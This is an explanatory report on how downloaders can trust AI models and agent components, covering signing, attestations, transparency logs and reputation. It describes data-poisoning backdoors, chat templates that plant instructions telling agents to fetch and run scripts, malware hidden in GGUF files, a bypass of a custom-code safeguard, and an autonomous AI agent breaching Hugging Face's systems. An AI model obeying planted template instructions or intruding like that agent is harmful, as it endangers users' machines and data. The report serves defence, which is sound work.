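# Provenance and reputation for AI models, agents and their components: signing, attestation, transparency logs and ratings

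## What has to be trusted when someone downloads a model or an agent component?

A trained AI model is a set of files. Some developers publish theirs, and other people then copy, alter and republish them, much of it through model hubs, which are public sites for uploading and downloading models. Hugging Face is the largest. In September it had more than 3 million models, along with 500,000 datasets, 1 million applications and more than 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the post that announced Nvidia's agreement to buy the company.

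An AI agent is a program in which a model acts, for instance by running commands or sending messages. It can load components that extend what it can do: a skill (a folder of written instructions, often with scripts), a plugin, or a tool server that connects it to other software. People find these components in registries, which are public catalogues like the ones programmers have long used for software packages. Nearly anyone can publish on a hub or in a registry. The Next Web (2026) reported that attacks on models and attacks on agent skills use different techniques, but both exploit the trust that developers place in shared repositories.

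Someone who downloads a model cannot usefully inspect it, because it consists of billions of numbers and nobody can reliably tell from them how the model will behave. The downloader therefore relies on indirect evidence, such as provenance and reputation. Provenance is the record of who made a thing, from what, and by which steps. Reputation is what a publisher's past conduct suggests about the next release. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argued that open models need better evidence of this kind, because an attacker can swap a model for malware and a developer can train one on poisoned data or with vulnerable software. Attackers had already exploited some of these weaknesses.

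### What a model repository holds

On a hub, each model has a repository, a folder that also keeps earlier versions. Its usual parts are these:

| Part | What it does | What a tampered copy can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced, and nearly all of the bytes | Change any behaviour of the model |
| Configuration | Gives the loading program the model's structure and settings | Direct the loading program to an attacker's code |
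| Optional code | Supports model designs that standard libraries lack | Anything a program can do on the user's machine |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens, the units a model processes | Garble or alter what the model reads |
| Chat template | Assembles instructions and conversation into one text | Add instructions that the user never sees |

The chat template is the least obvious part of a model download that has to be trusted. A model reads a conversation as one continuous text, and the template marks who said what. It is written in a small programming language with loops and conditions, and it runs again for every message. The template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*. Programs that run models usually prevent the template from accessing the user's files, but it can still add sentences to what the model reads.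 Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* describes it as a "quiet, persistent policy layer".

Some file formats allow a file to run code as soon as someone opens it. Pickle, the traditional format for PyTorch weights, is one of them. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a stack of instructions for rebuilding an object, which the loading program carries out in order. Some of those instructions can import and call a function, so opening the weights can run whatever code the publisher put there. Recent versions of PyTorch block such calls by default. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed as an alternative, holds a list of number arrays and the numbers themselves, with nothing to execute. Its loader also rejects any file in which the listed arrays do not account for all of the data, according to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached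 2400+ Victims*.

Most compressed models for personal computers circulate as GGUF files, each of which contains the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template. Loading the weights doesn't run any code, but the template is a program. The software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts of the file listed in the header, so it ignores anything after the last weight without warning.

Custom code in a model repository is supposed to run only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws that bypassed this safeguard in Diffusers, a library with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked a repository in one step and loaded its code in another, so a repository could pass the check and still run custom code. Hugging Face fixed the library on 1 May by moving the check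 to the loading step.

### From the developer to the agent

The developer of an open model with nine billion weights, for example, chooses the training text, trains the model and publishes the weights at 16 bits each, about 18 gigabytes in total. Everyone who later uses or builds on the model inherits those choices, including any mistake about the data.

A fine-tuner then trains the model further on its own examples and publishes the changed weights. The change can be as large as the fine-tuner likes. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed the safety limits, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Those publishers disclose what they did, but another could make an equally large change without disclosing it.

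The next person in the chain, the quantizer, compresses the weights, often to about four bits each, so that the 18 gigabytes shrink to roughly 4.5 and fit on a laptop. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers typically release only the full-precision weights and leave the compressed files to community members. The paper reports more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026. The quantizer has considerable freedom, because the result depends on more than the developer's weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) also lists the compression recipe, the calibration data, the software and hardware used, and the tokenizer, template and other metadata. The quantizer usually supplies their own 16-bit conversion of the weights too. Even if the developer signed the original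 release, no signature links it to the compressed file that people run.

The hub stores the file, scans it, decides how prominently to show it and distributes it. A dishonest hub or an intruder could substitute a different file. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company saw no evidence of tampering with public models. Mascellino attributes the intrusion to OpenAI's models. A publisher can also replace a file under the same name at any time, so two people who download "the same" model a day apart may get different files unless both request the same specific version.

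On the user's machine, a runtime such as llama.cpp or Ollama loads the file and applies the template. The runtime's developers decide how tightly the template is confined and whether the user can substitute another. If the runtime serves an agent, a planted instruction can produce a command instead of just an odd sentence in a chat window, and the agent's permissions determine how much damage that command can do. The agent may also have loaded skills and tool servers from other strangers, each with its own history. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that some production models have dozens of contributing parties.

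### Five questions and the tools that bear on them

Suppose a clinic wants a small model to summarise letters, and finds a compressed copy that a volunteer made from a well-known developer's release.

The clinic can begin with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method gives the word "hello" a fingerprint that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" one that begins 185f8db3. If the clinic's file has the same hash as the volunteer's, the two files are identical byte for byte. The comparison is only as reliable as the source of the volunteer's hash, because someone who can replace a file on a web page can usually replace the hash printed beside it.

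A signature deals with that weakness. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, describes how the signer computes the hash and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature without knowing the key. The clinic now knows that the holder of the volunteer's key vouched for these bytes, but not whether the volunteer is honest. Hugging Face likewise says that signing an upload guarantees the file's origin but not its safety. A signature also covers only the data the signer included. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) observes that publishers often sign only the weights and that people keep changing templates and settings afterwards.

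An attestation is a signed claim. A build service might attest that the clinic's file was produced by running a named version of the compression program on the developer's file, identified by its hash. Several attestations together can make up a provenance record. SLSA is a public framework that grades how well a software build and its provenance record resist tampering. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a provenance record under SLSA covers the builder's identity, the build instructions and parameters, the environment, and the hashes of all inputs.

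Reputation is looser evidence, such as three years of uploads with many downloads and no complaints. A reputation system collects this evidence and shows it to later users.

The clinic still needs a verification policy, a rule set in advance about which signers and claims it will accept. Without one, a valid signature is not enough reason to accept a download, because a malicious volunteer can produce a valid signature too.

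Five separate questions are in play here, and people who speak of a "verified" model often mean only one or two of them.

1. *Who published this?* A signature ties the file to a key or an account. Whether that account belongs to the person the clinic has in mind is a further matter.
2. *Are the bytes unchanged?* A hash settles this, given a reference value from a source the clinic trusts.
3. *What process made it?* Attestations bear on this, and they are worth as much as the system that signed them.
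4. *What does it derive from?* This is the model's lineage. Anyone can write a famous parent's name into a title, so the claim needs support from a build record or from tests on the model itself.
5. *How does it behave?* Only testing and experience address this directly. Good answers to the other four make it easier to know whom to blame.

### Harm in the weights

A scanner can, at least in principle, find a program hidden in a model file, because the program doesn't belong there. Training can also leave harmful behaviour in the weights themselves. The usual worry is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A backdoored model's weights are ordinary numbers in an ordinary file, so there is no hidden program for a scanner to find.

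Planting a backdoor may take less poisoned data than researchers had assumed. Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, which for a large model would be an impractical amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every combination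 three times, training 72 models in total.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

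The experiment is good evidence about how poisoning scales, but much weaker evidence that anyone could plant a useful backdoor in a finished assistant. Gibberish is easy to measure and does little harm. The other behaviours tested were also simple. In one, the model switched from English to German, and in the other, tested in fine-tuning, it complied with requests it would otherwise refuse. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. The team did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and its largest model was small by current standards.

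An honest developer could publish such a model without knowing it, and the clinic would still find a matching hash, a valid signature and an accurate build record. If someone later found the poisoned documents, a record of the training data would at least show which models were trained on them.

### The malspark scan of November 2026

In the broadest recent search for harmful models, by the security project malspark, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*) and 572,184 chat templates (ThreatRoundup, 2026, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*). It found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total by the next day. Nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected. Düzgün acknowledges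 in the post that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, although the headline reads "2400+ Victims".

Two of the models, with 1,946 of the downloads, came from a new account named Mir2k. The account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected to appear soon. It uploaded the two real models on 22 and 24 November. Each contained a Windows program for remote control and password theft, placed after the last weight, where runtimes do not read. The chat templates were clean at first, so the program did not run and the models worked normally. On 26 November the account replaced both templates with ones that made the models open every reply with a command. The hidden program started when a user ran that command, not when the model was loaded.

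The other three, from an account named timdedid, were identical copies of one small model. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction for any agent with command-line access to fetch and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Several safeguards failed here for different reasons. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page says that every file is scanned at each new version, yet antivirus engines raised no alert on the live files. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), published on the German site KIberblick, cites Hugging Face documentation that sets a limit of 2 gigabytes per scanned file, which most nine-billion-weight models exceed even after compression. Safetensors would have rejected the extra bytes, but GGUF runtimes ignored them. Users who had stayed on the 24 November version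 would have avoided the new template, but they would still have had the dormant program on disk, in a file whose hash matched. A signature alone would not have helped either, because Mir2k could have signed both versions.

The same hash did help identify a known bad file. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but a copy of a timdedid model was still available from Ollama's public library. KIberblick found the copy and identified it by its hash, which exactly matched the malicious original's.

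Five in 3.27 million is about 1.5 per million, but this rate is not the odds of downloading something harmful, because the scan looked only for hijacked templates and hidden bytes in GGUF files on a single day. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes another campaign, whose 13 repositories Hugging Face had disabled two days before the scan. Two of them posed as models, and the rest were tests and stores for stolen data. The attack relied on pickle files and optional code, and one of the supposed models had no weights. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports a fake copy of an OpenAI release, which had been gone since May. Fadilpašić's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026) reports pages on both sites that sent visitors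 to malware elsewhere, an attack that needs no model file.

Results from other scans vary with what they counted. An unsigned web page about a tool named *Canary* reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, roughly six times malspark's rate for GGUF repositories. An older analysis of over 116,000 GGUF models, carried by the software index Ecosyste.ms, found one dangerous template, which was a researcher's own exploit, and about 70 suspicious ones. The security firm Protect AI flagged "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of more than four million models, The Next Web reported. That is up to 13,000 per million, but the definition is loose enough to include much that never hurt anyone. Malspark's figure of five is best read as a minimum for two particular tricks on one November day, and its method could not have found a backdoor in the weights.

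## What does a signature on a model prove?

A signature on a model proves that whoever controlled a particular key or account vouched for a particular set of files, and nobody can forge it without that key or account. A user who accepted only models signed by a known developer would therefore have refused all five malicious models in the November 2026 scan, which came from two accounts with no established reputation.

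A publisher can sign claims about a model as well as its files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim ties a model to a hash. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim adds some other fact, such as a test score. The paper recommends the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), which so far deals mainly with integrity.

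### From a folder of files to a signed bundle

Traditional ways of signing software don't work well for a model's folder of files. A publisher could sign each file separately, but then anyone could combine signed files from different releases and every signature would still pass. Signing the whole folder as one archive prevents that, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that the publisher then has to sign and redistribute many gigabytes again after a small edit to a settings file.

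Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the solution that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, adopted in 2025. The publisher signs one list of hashes that covers the whole folder. The signing tool works in five steps:

1. It computes a hash of every file. It can also split a very large file and hash the pieces in parallel.
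2. It writes each file's path and hash into a list called a manifest, using a fixed layout so that the same folder always produces the same text.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement. In-toto is a general format for claims about software, with one part for the things the claim concerns and another for what the signer claims about them. The first part holds the paths and hashes. The developers plan to use the second for information such as a model's documentation.
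4. It signs the statement and stores statement and signature together in an envelope, in a format called the Dead Simple Signing Envelope.
5. It adds whatever a user needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves the result as a separate file, the bundle, which the publisher can store beside the model.

The signature bundle is separate from the model files, so the publisher doesn't have to alter them, and one method works for every file format. SLSA's *Software attestations* recommends the same envelope and statement for ordinary software, so existing tools can read much of a model's signature.

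A toy model has three files, each only a few characters long. The table gives the first eight digits of each file's real SHA-256 hash. After the publisher signs the folder, someone changes the template from "hello" to "Hello".

| File | Signed contents | Hash in the signed list | Hash on the user's disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | abc | ba7816bf | ba7816bf |
| Configuration | {} | 44136fa3 | 44136fa3 |
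| Chat template | hello | 2cf24dba | 185f8db3 |

To verify the model, the tool opens the bundle, checks that the signer is the expected one and that the signature is valid for the statement, and extracts the signed list. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the list. Two hashes match but the template's does not, so verification fails.

The attacker could update the template's hash in the list, but the signature covers the whole list and would no longer be valid. The attacker would have to sign the new list with a different key, and the check on the signer would then fail.

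A missing file also causes verification to fail. Red Hat demonstrated this with IBM's Granite 3.2, a two-billion-parameter model, by signing the model's folder and then deleting its configuration file. The tool reported a "signature mismatch", although only the folder had changed, not the signature. An extra file would also make the list of files differ from the signed one.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It advises users to verify the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it into memory.

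### Whose key?

OMS accepts several kinds of key. They differ in what the signer has to protect and what the user has to know beforehand.

| Method | What the signer keeps | What the user must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | A secret key, in a file or on a security device | The matching public key | The key carries no name, and a thief can sign with it |
| Certificate chain | A secret key and a certificate naming its owner | The certificate of an authority that vouches for the owner | A thief can still sign with the key |
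| Keyless signing | A login account or an automated job | The account's name and the service that runs the login | Anyone who takes over the account can sign |

A publisher can also issue its own certificate, called a self-signed certificate. This certificate puts a name on the key, but nobody else vouches for the name, so the user has to get the certificate from a reliable source.

Keyless signing, which uses a key only briefly, comes from Sigstore, an open-source project that runs a free signing service. The signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated job presents a credential from the platform it runs on. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account or job. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signing tool also records the signature in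 a public log, so users can still verify it after the certificate expires.

Sigstore recommends keyless signing as the default for models. Its main advantage is that the publisher has no long-lived key to lose. But it usually depends on Sigstore's public services, so an organisation whose servers have no internet access needs ordinary keys, certificates or a private copy of those services.

Whichever method the publisher chooses, the user must decide in advance whose signature to accept. The bundle contains the signer's key or certificate, so a tool that relied on the bundle alone would accept anyone's signature, including an attacker's. Verification has "no sensible defaults", according to the documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the main tool for OMS. To check a keyless signature, the user has to supply the expected account and the login service.

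Suppose the volunteer who compressed the clinic's model signs it with a GitHub account. The clinic has to learn the account's name from a source it already trusts, such as earlier correspondence, rather than from the page that offers the model, which an attacker might control.

A valid signature from the expected party does not prove that a model is the one the user wanted. Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older version with a known fault, or a different model from the same publisher. Both have valid signatures from the expected party. The user's verification policy should therefore name the model and, where possible, the version. It can also require an exact hash, which rules out both substitutions, but somebody then has to update the hash for every new release.

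### Who signs, and who checks

Google (2023) proposed an early plan to make signatures routine. Machine-learning frameworks would sign models when developers saved them and verify the signatures when users loaded them, and hubs would badge signed models. By late 2026 some publishers were signing their models, but users still had to make a deliberate effort to check the signatures.

NVIDIA has gone furthest. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and that the catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge. But an NVIDIA security guide says only that signing has started and that complete coverage is an eventual goal, so users should look for the badge.

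NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, the company's software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums but leaves users to verify the signature themselves. To do so, they have to find the model's 64-character profile number, look up the matching version in a settings file, download the model, signature and certificate, and run a separate tool. This checks the new download, not the files already inside a running system. The certificate also comes from NVIDIA's catalogue service, so an intruder who controlled that service might replace the model, signature and certificate together, though a user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice.

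OpenSSF describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's hub for datasets and models, that automatically signs models when publishers upload them. This saves publishers the work of signing, but a signature made during upload cannot reveal whether someone changed the model between training and upload.

Hugging Face matters more because it is larger. Publishers can choose to sign individual changes to a repository with GPG, an older signing tool separate from OMS, and Hugging Face marks those changes as verified. They can also store an OMS bundle in the repository like any other file, but users have to know it is there and how to check it. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, which announced the first stable version of OpenSSF's signing tool, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) complained that neither Hugging Face nor Kaggle gave any indication that an uploaded model matched what its developer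 had meant to train.

Kliukovkin's July 2026 study of KServe is the best recent evidence on whether model signatures are checked. KServe is a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across groups of servers. It usually downloads a model each time it starts a new copy of the service, and it doesn't verify the download. Kliukovkin concluded that publishers had begun to sign models in earnest but that enforcement at download "remains manual".

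Kubernetes has tools that reject unsigned software before it starts. They work for a model packaged like ordinary server software, because the package's hash is available in advance. Most KServe models are loose files in online storage or on a hub, and KServe fetches them after those tools have run. A Red Hat add-on can check OMS signatures on the downloaded files, but an operator has to install it and select the services it should cover.

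Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into the part of KServe that downloads models. The proposal was still under review at the time of the study. In its strict mode, the service would refuse to start if the signature were wrong or missing, or if the checking program crashed. Refusing models with missing signatures matters because an attacker who can replace a model can usually delete the signature beside it. Signing therefore eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model only for users who refuse unsigned models, although the Coalition for Secure AI writes that signing eliminates it "completely".

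The study did not cover programs for personal computers, such as Ollama and llama.cpp. Automatic checking would be harder there in one respect, because someone would need to draw up and maintain a list of accepted publishers for the general public, whereas a company can make its own.

### What it costs to hash a large model

To check a signature, a computer has to read and hash every byte the user wants to verify. Kliukovkin measured this overhead on a cloud server, using files of 2, 14 and 140 gigabytes. The largest was about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight.

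| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 seconds | 2,220.4 seconds |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

Hashing the largest file as it arrived added no measurable time, but hashing it afterwards added almost 20 minutes, or 53%. Most of that time went to reading the file from disk again, because it was too large for the server's 32 gigabytes of memory. At the disk's rated speed, this takes about 18 minutes, so a faster disk would reduce the delay. The study did not time the signature check itself, but that step doesn't take longer for larger models.

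A check at download leaves a gap, because someone with access to the disk could alter the model before the computer loads it. *Sentry* closes most of this gap by checking the weights in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that will run them. Checking at every load is practical only if hashing is fast. In the paper's tests, hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash method.

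Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and has the GPU hash many blocks at once. Ordinary hashing can't be split up this way because it works through a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before. Sentry then combines the block hashes in pairs, repeatedly, until one hash remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The Merkle tree's final hash differs from an ordinary hash of the same data, so the publisher has to sign a hash computed in the same way.

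The largest speed-up was 269 times, for GPT2-XL with the SHA3 hash function. The gain was smaller with the more common SHA-256, between 1.1 and 30 times in the main tests, because modern processors have special instructions for it. It reached about 52 times on a data-centre GPU. GPT2-XL was the largest model tested, and the software runs only on NVIDIA GPUs.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* proposes a similar design for Intel hardware. It estimates that an ordinary processor can take several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes. Elsewhere it estimates that hashing 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes would take 50 to 100 hours, which works out to only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. Neither figure was measured, so both are weak evidence that ordinary processors are too slow.

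For someone who downloads a model once, the time the check takes is therefore no reason to skip it. GPU hashing is more useful to companies that load models many times a day and want to check them each time. Sentry's model check covers only the weights, though, because chat templates and settings are not loaded into the GPU's memory with them.

### Files outside the signature

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested what can happen when a publisher signs the weights but not the wrapper, the code that prepares the model's input and edits its answer. The researchers put a hidden marker in the wrapper and matching values in a settings file. When both were present, the wrapper altered the finished answer, for instance by adding a banner, while the weights stayed the same.

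The researchers tested this on fifteen models and reported the main results for five. The altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases with no defence, and in 75% to 82% when the weights were signed but not the wrapper or settings.

The drop is not good evidence that partial signing helps, because a signature on the weights has no effect on an unsigned wrapper. The hidden condition worked every time, and the paper attributes results below 100% to the way programs displayed, parsed or filtered the answers. When the publisher signs the whole bundle, any change to the wrapper or settings makes verification fail. The paper presents this as a consequence of the design, not an experimental result.

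Ordinary performance tests would probably have missed the change. Scores moved by less than two percentage points on six of seven benchmarks. The exception was image captioning, where the added text lowered the caption's score.

The result is unsurprising, since the victim runs the attacker's code, but the experiment is a useful warning that a "signed" model may run with code the signature doesn't cover. OMS avoids this problem if the publisher signs the whole model folder, but a wrapper often comes from a separate code repository. A company that combines the two should also sign the combination and check that signature before running it.

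### Names that change hands

People usually identify a model on Hugging Face by an account name followed by a model name, and many programs download models by that name alone. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that other people could register abandoned account names. The new owner of an account name could then create a model with the same full name as an old one, and any program that still used that name would download the new owner's files.

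This works without anyone breaking into an account or altering a file. The hub reports the name correctly, but the name now belongs to someone else. A program that asks for one exact version is safer, because the new repository won't contain that version and the download will fail.

A signature also helps if the user expects a particular key or login account, not just the name on the hub. The new owner can sign the replacement model but cannot produce the old publisher's signature. If the user accepts any valid signature, the replacement passes.

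Keyless signing has a similar weakness, because the expected identity is often an email address or the location of an automated job in a code repository, and these can change hands. If a company lets its internet domain expire, the next owner may be able to receive its email and use the old address to open a login account. So users need to review their lists of accepted signers from time to time, and publishers need to announce when they stop using an identity.

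### A valid signature on a bad model

A user might verify every file, specify the right signer and version, and still get a bad model, such as one with a backdoor from poisoned training data. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

Signing additional claims helps only as far as the signer is reliable. If a developer signs a statement that a model scored 90% on a medical test, the signature proves that the developer made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the test was good or that the developer kept its questions out of the training data. Meiklejohn and colleagues explore ways for publishers to prove some properties of their datasets, so that users would have to take less on trust.

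A signature makes it harder for a publisher to deny having released a bad model. The Coalition for Secure AI relies on this, reasoning that users who catch a signer in a false claim can stop trusting that signer's other work. The threat of losing trust matters to an established company, but it matters little to someone who opened an account that week, as Mir2k did, and can open another.

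## How does a transparency log expose a dishonest or compromised publisher?

A transparency log is a public list of releases that nobody can change without being noticed. If users' software rejects any file not on the list, an attacker who wants to give one victim a special version has to record it there, where the real publisher can find it.

A signature alone doesn't expose a dishonest or compromised publisher. Suppose a thief copies the signing key of the volunteer who compressed the clinic's model, signs a doctored copy and arranges for only the clinic to receive it. The clinic's check passes because the copy was signed with the right key. Everyone else still gets the good file, so nobody complains, and the volunteer has no reason to suspect a theft. A dishonest volunteer could do the same with their own key.

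Meiklejohn and colleagues doubt that technical measures can prevent such attacks, since many start with a leaked credential or a misleading name. They propose detecting the attacks instead.

### Checking a log without trusting its operator

The log's operator could cheat too, by leaving an entry out or deleting one later. Cox (2019), in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, describes a design that lets users catch both. It relies on a Merkle tree, the structure that Sentry uses to hash weights. Here is the tree for a log with eight entries, A to H:

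```
                  root
              /          \
         ABCD              EFGH
        /    \            /    \
      AB      CD        EF      GH
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    A    B  C    D    E    F  G    H
```

The bottom row holds the hash of each entry. AB is the hash of A and B joined together, ABCD is the hash of AB and CD, and so on up to the root, which the operator signs and publishes. A change to any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

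Suppose the third entry records the clinic's model. To prove that it is in the log, the operator sends three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. The clinic's software then works its way up the tree:

1. It hashes the entry itself, which gives C.
2. It combines C with D to get CD.
3. It combines AB with CD to get ABCD.
4. It combines ABCD with EFGH and compares the result with the signed root.

This is an inclusion proof. If the entry were missing from the log, the operator could not find three hashes that lead to the signed root without breaking the hash function.

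Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log with an entry for each of three million models needs a proof of about 22 hashes, because 21 doublings of a single entry give only 2.1 million entries and 22 give 4.2 million. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes up 704 bytes, compared with 96 megabytes for the full list of three million hashes.

The clinic also needs to know that the operator hasn't rewritten earlier entries. Suppose its software last checked the log when it had six entries and kept that day's root, the hash of ABCD and EF. The operator now sends a consistency proof containing ABCD, EF and GH. The software combines ABCD with EF and should get the old root. It then combines EF with GH, combines ABCD with the result, and should get the new root. If the operator had altered entry B since the last check, no single value of ABCD would produce both roots.

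### Split views, witnesses and monitors

Both proofs can pass even if the operator keeps two logs, one containing the doctored copy for the clinic and one for everybody else. This is called a split view. Ben Laurie wrote in a draft specification for logs of web certificates that people can detect it efficiently by comparing roots and consistency proofs. If two users hold different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, the signatures prove that the operator cheated.

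A witness is an independent organisation that compares the roots a log publishes. It stores the last root it saw, requires a consistency proof for each new one, and adds its signature only if the proof is valid. If everyone's software requires signatures from the same three witnesses, the operator can maintain a split view only by getting all three to sign both logs.

Witnesses leave judging the entries to a monitor, a program that reads each new entry and raises an alert when it finds a name on its list. The publisher has to run one, or pay someone to, because only the publisher knows which releases are genuine. In the clinic's case, the volunteer would get an alert about a signature they never made, and could then warn users and replace the key. Sigstore gives a similar reason for companies to log their models: a rogue insider could otherwise release one in the company's name.

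A log is of little use against a stolen key unless the publisher monitors the log. Even then, the alert comes after the release, and the clinic may already have run the doctored model. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study, Sigstore users called its log a major advantage but complained about the manual effort of monitoring it.

### How browsers made logging universal

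The best evidence that transparency logs work comes from the web. To open a secure connection, a browser relies on a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to a particular website. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. For weeks, someone used the Google certificate to intercept the connections of people in Iran. Most browsers accepted it because DigiNotar's signature was genuine. The attack was discovered after Chrome, which had a built-in list of Google's real keys, showed a warning and a user in Iran asked about it online.

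Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it. The website sends these promises to the browser with the certificate. The browser can check the promises immediately and wait until later to check that the logs included the certificate, so pages don't load more slowly.

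The logs soon exposed real failures. In September 2015 Google found a logged certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, had issued it in what Symantec said was a test. Outside researchers later used the logs to find many more faulty Symantec certificates, and by October 2018 Chrome had stopped trusting the company's old certificates altogether.

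Participation by certificate authorities became nearly universal because browsers began to require logging. Chrome began to require it for all newly issued certificates on 30 April 2018, Apple followed that October, and Firefox followed in 2025. A certificate authority that did not log its certificates would have been selling certificates that most visitors' browsers rejected.

Monitoring has been less reliable than logging. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, which uses that internet address for a public service. Anyone could have found the certificates in the logs, but nobody reported them until September 2025. Cloudflare, which offers certificate monitoring to its customers, admitted it should have caught them.

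### Go's checksum database and Sigstore's Rekor

Google later generalised the design for other kinds of data in Trillian, which Google's *Transparent Logging* describes. Go programmers have relied on one such log, the checksum database, since 2019. When the `go` command downloads a version of a public package that is new to a project, it hashes the files and stops if the result differs from the hash that the database holds for that name and version. Publishers don't have to sign anything, because the database fetches each version the first time someone asks for it and records the hash. If a publisher later changes the files under the same version number, new users will therefore get an error.

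Rekor, the log behind Sigstore's keyless signing, records signatures. The signing tool submits the file's hash, the signature and the short-lived certificate, and Rekor returns an inclusion proof that the publisher can store with the model. In tests by Meiklejohn and colleagues, signing took about half a second on top of hashing, mostly for the call to Rekor. Checking the signature and proof added about six milliseconds and needed no internet connection.

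| | Certificate Transparency | Go's checksum database | Rekor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an entry links | A website and a key | A package version and a hash | A signer and a hash |
| Who adds it | Usually the certificate authority | The database, at the first request | The signer |
| What enforces the check | Browsers, by default | The `go` command, by default | A verification tool, if the user runs it |
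| What the owner should look for | Certificates they never ordered | Versions they never released | Signatures they never made |

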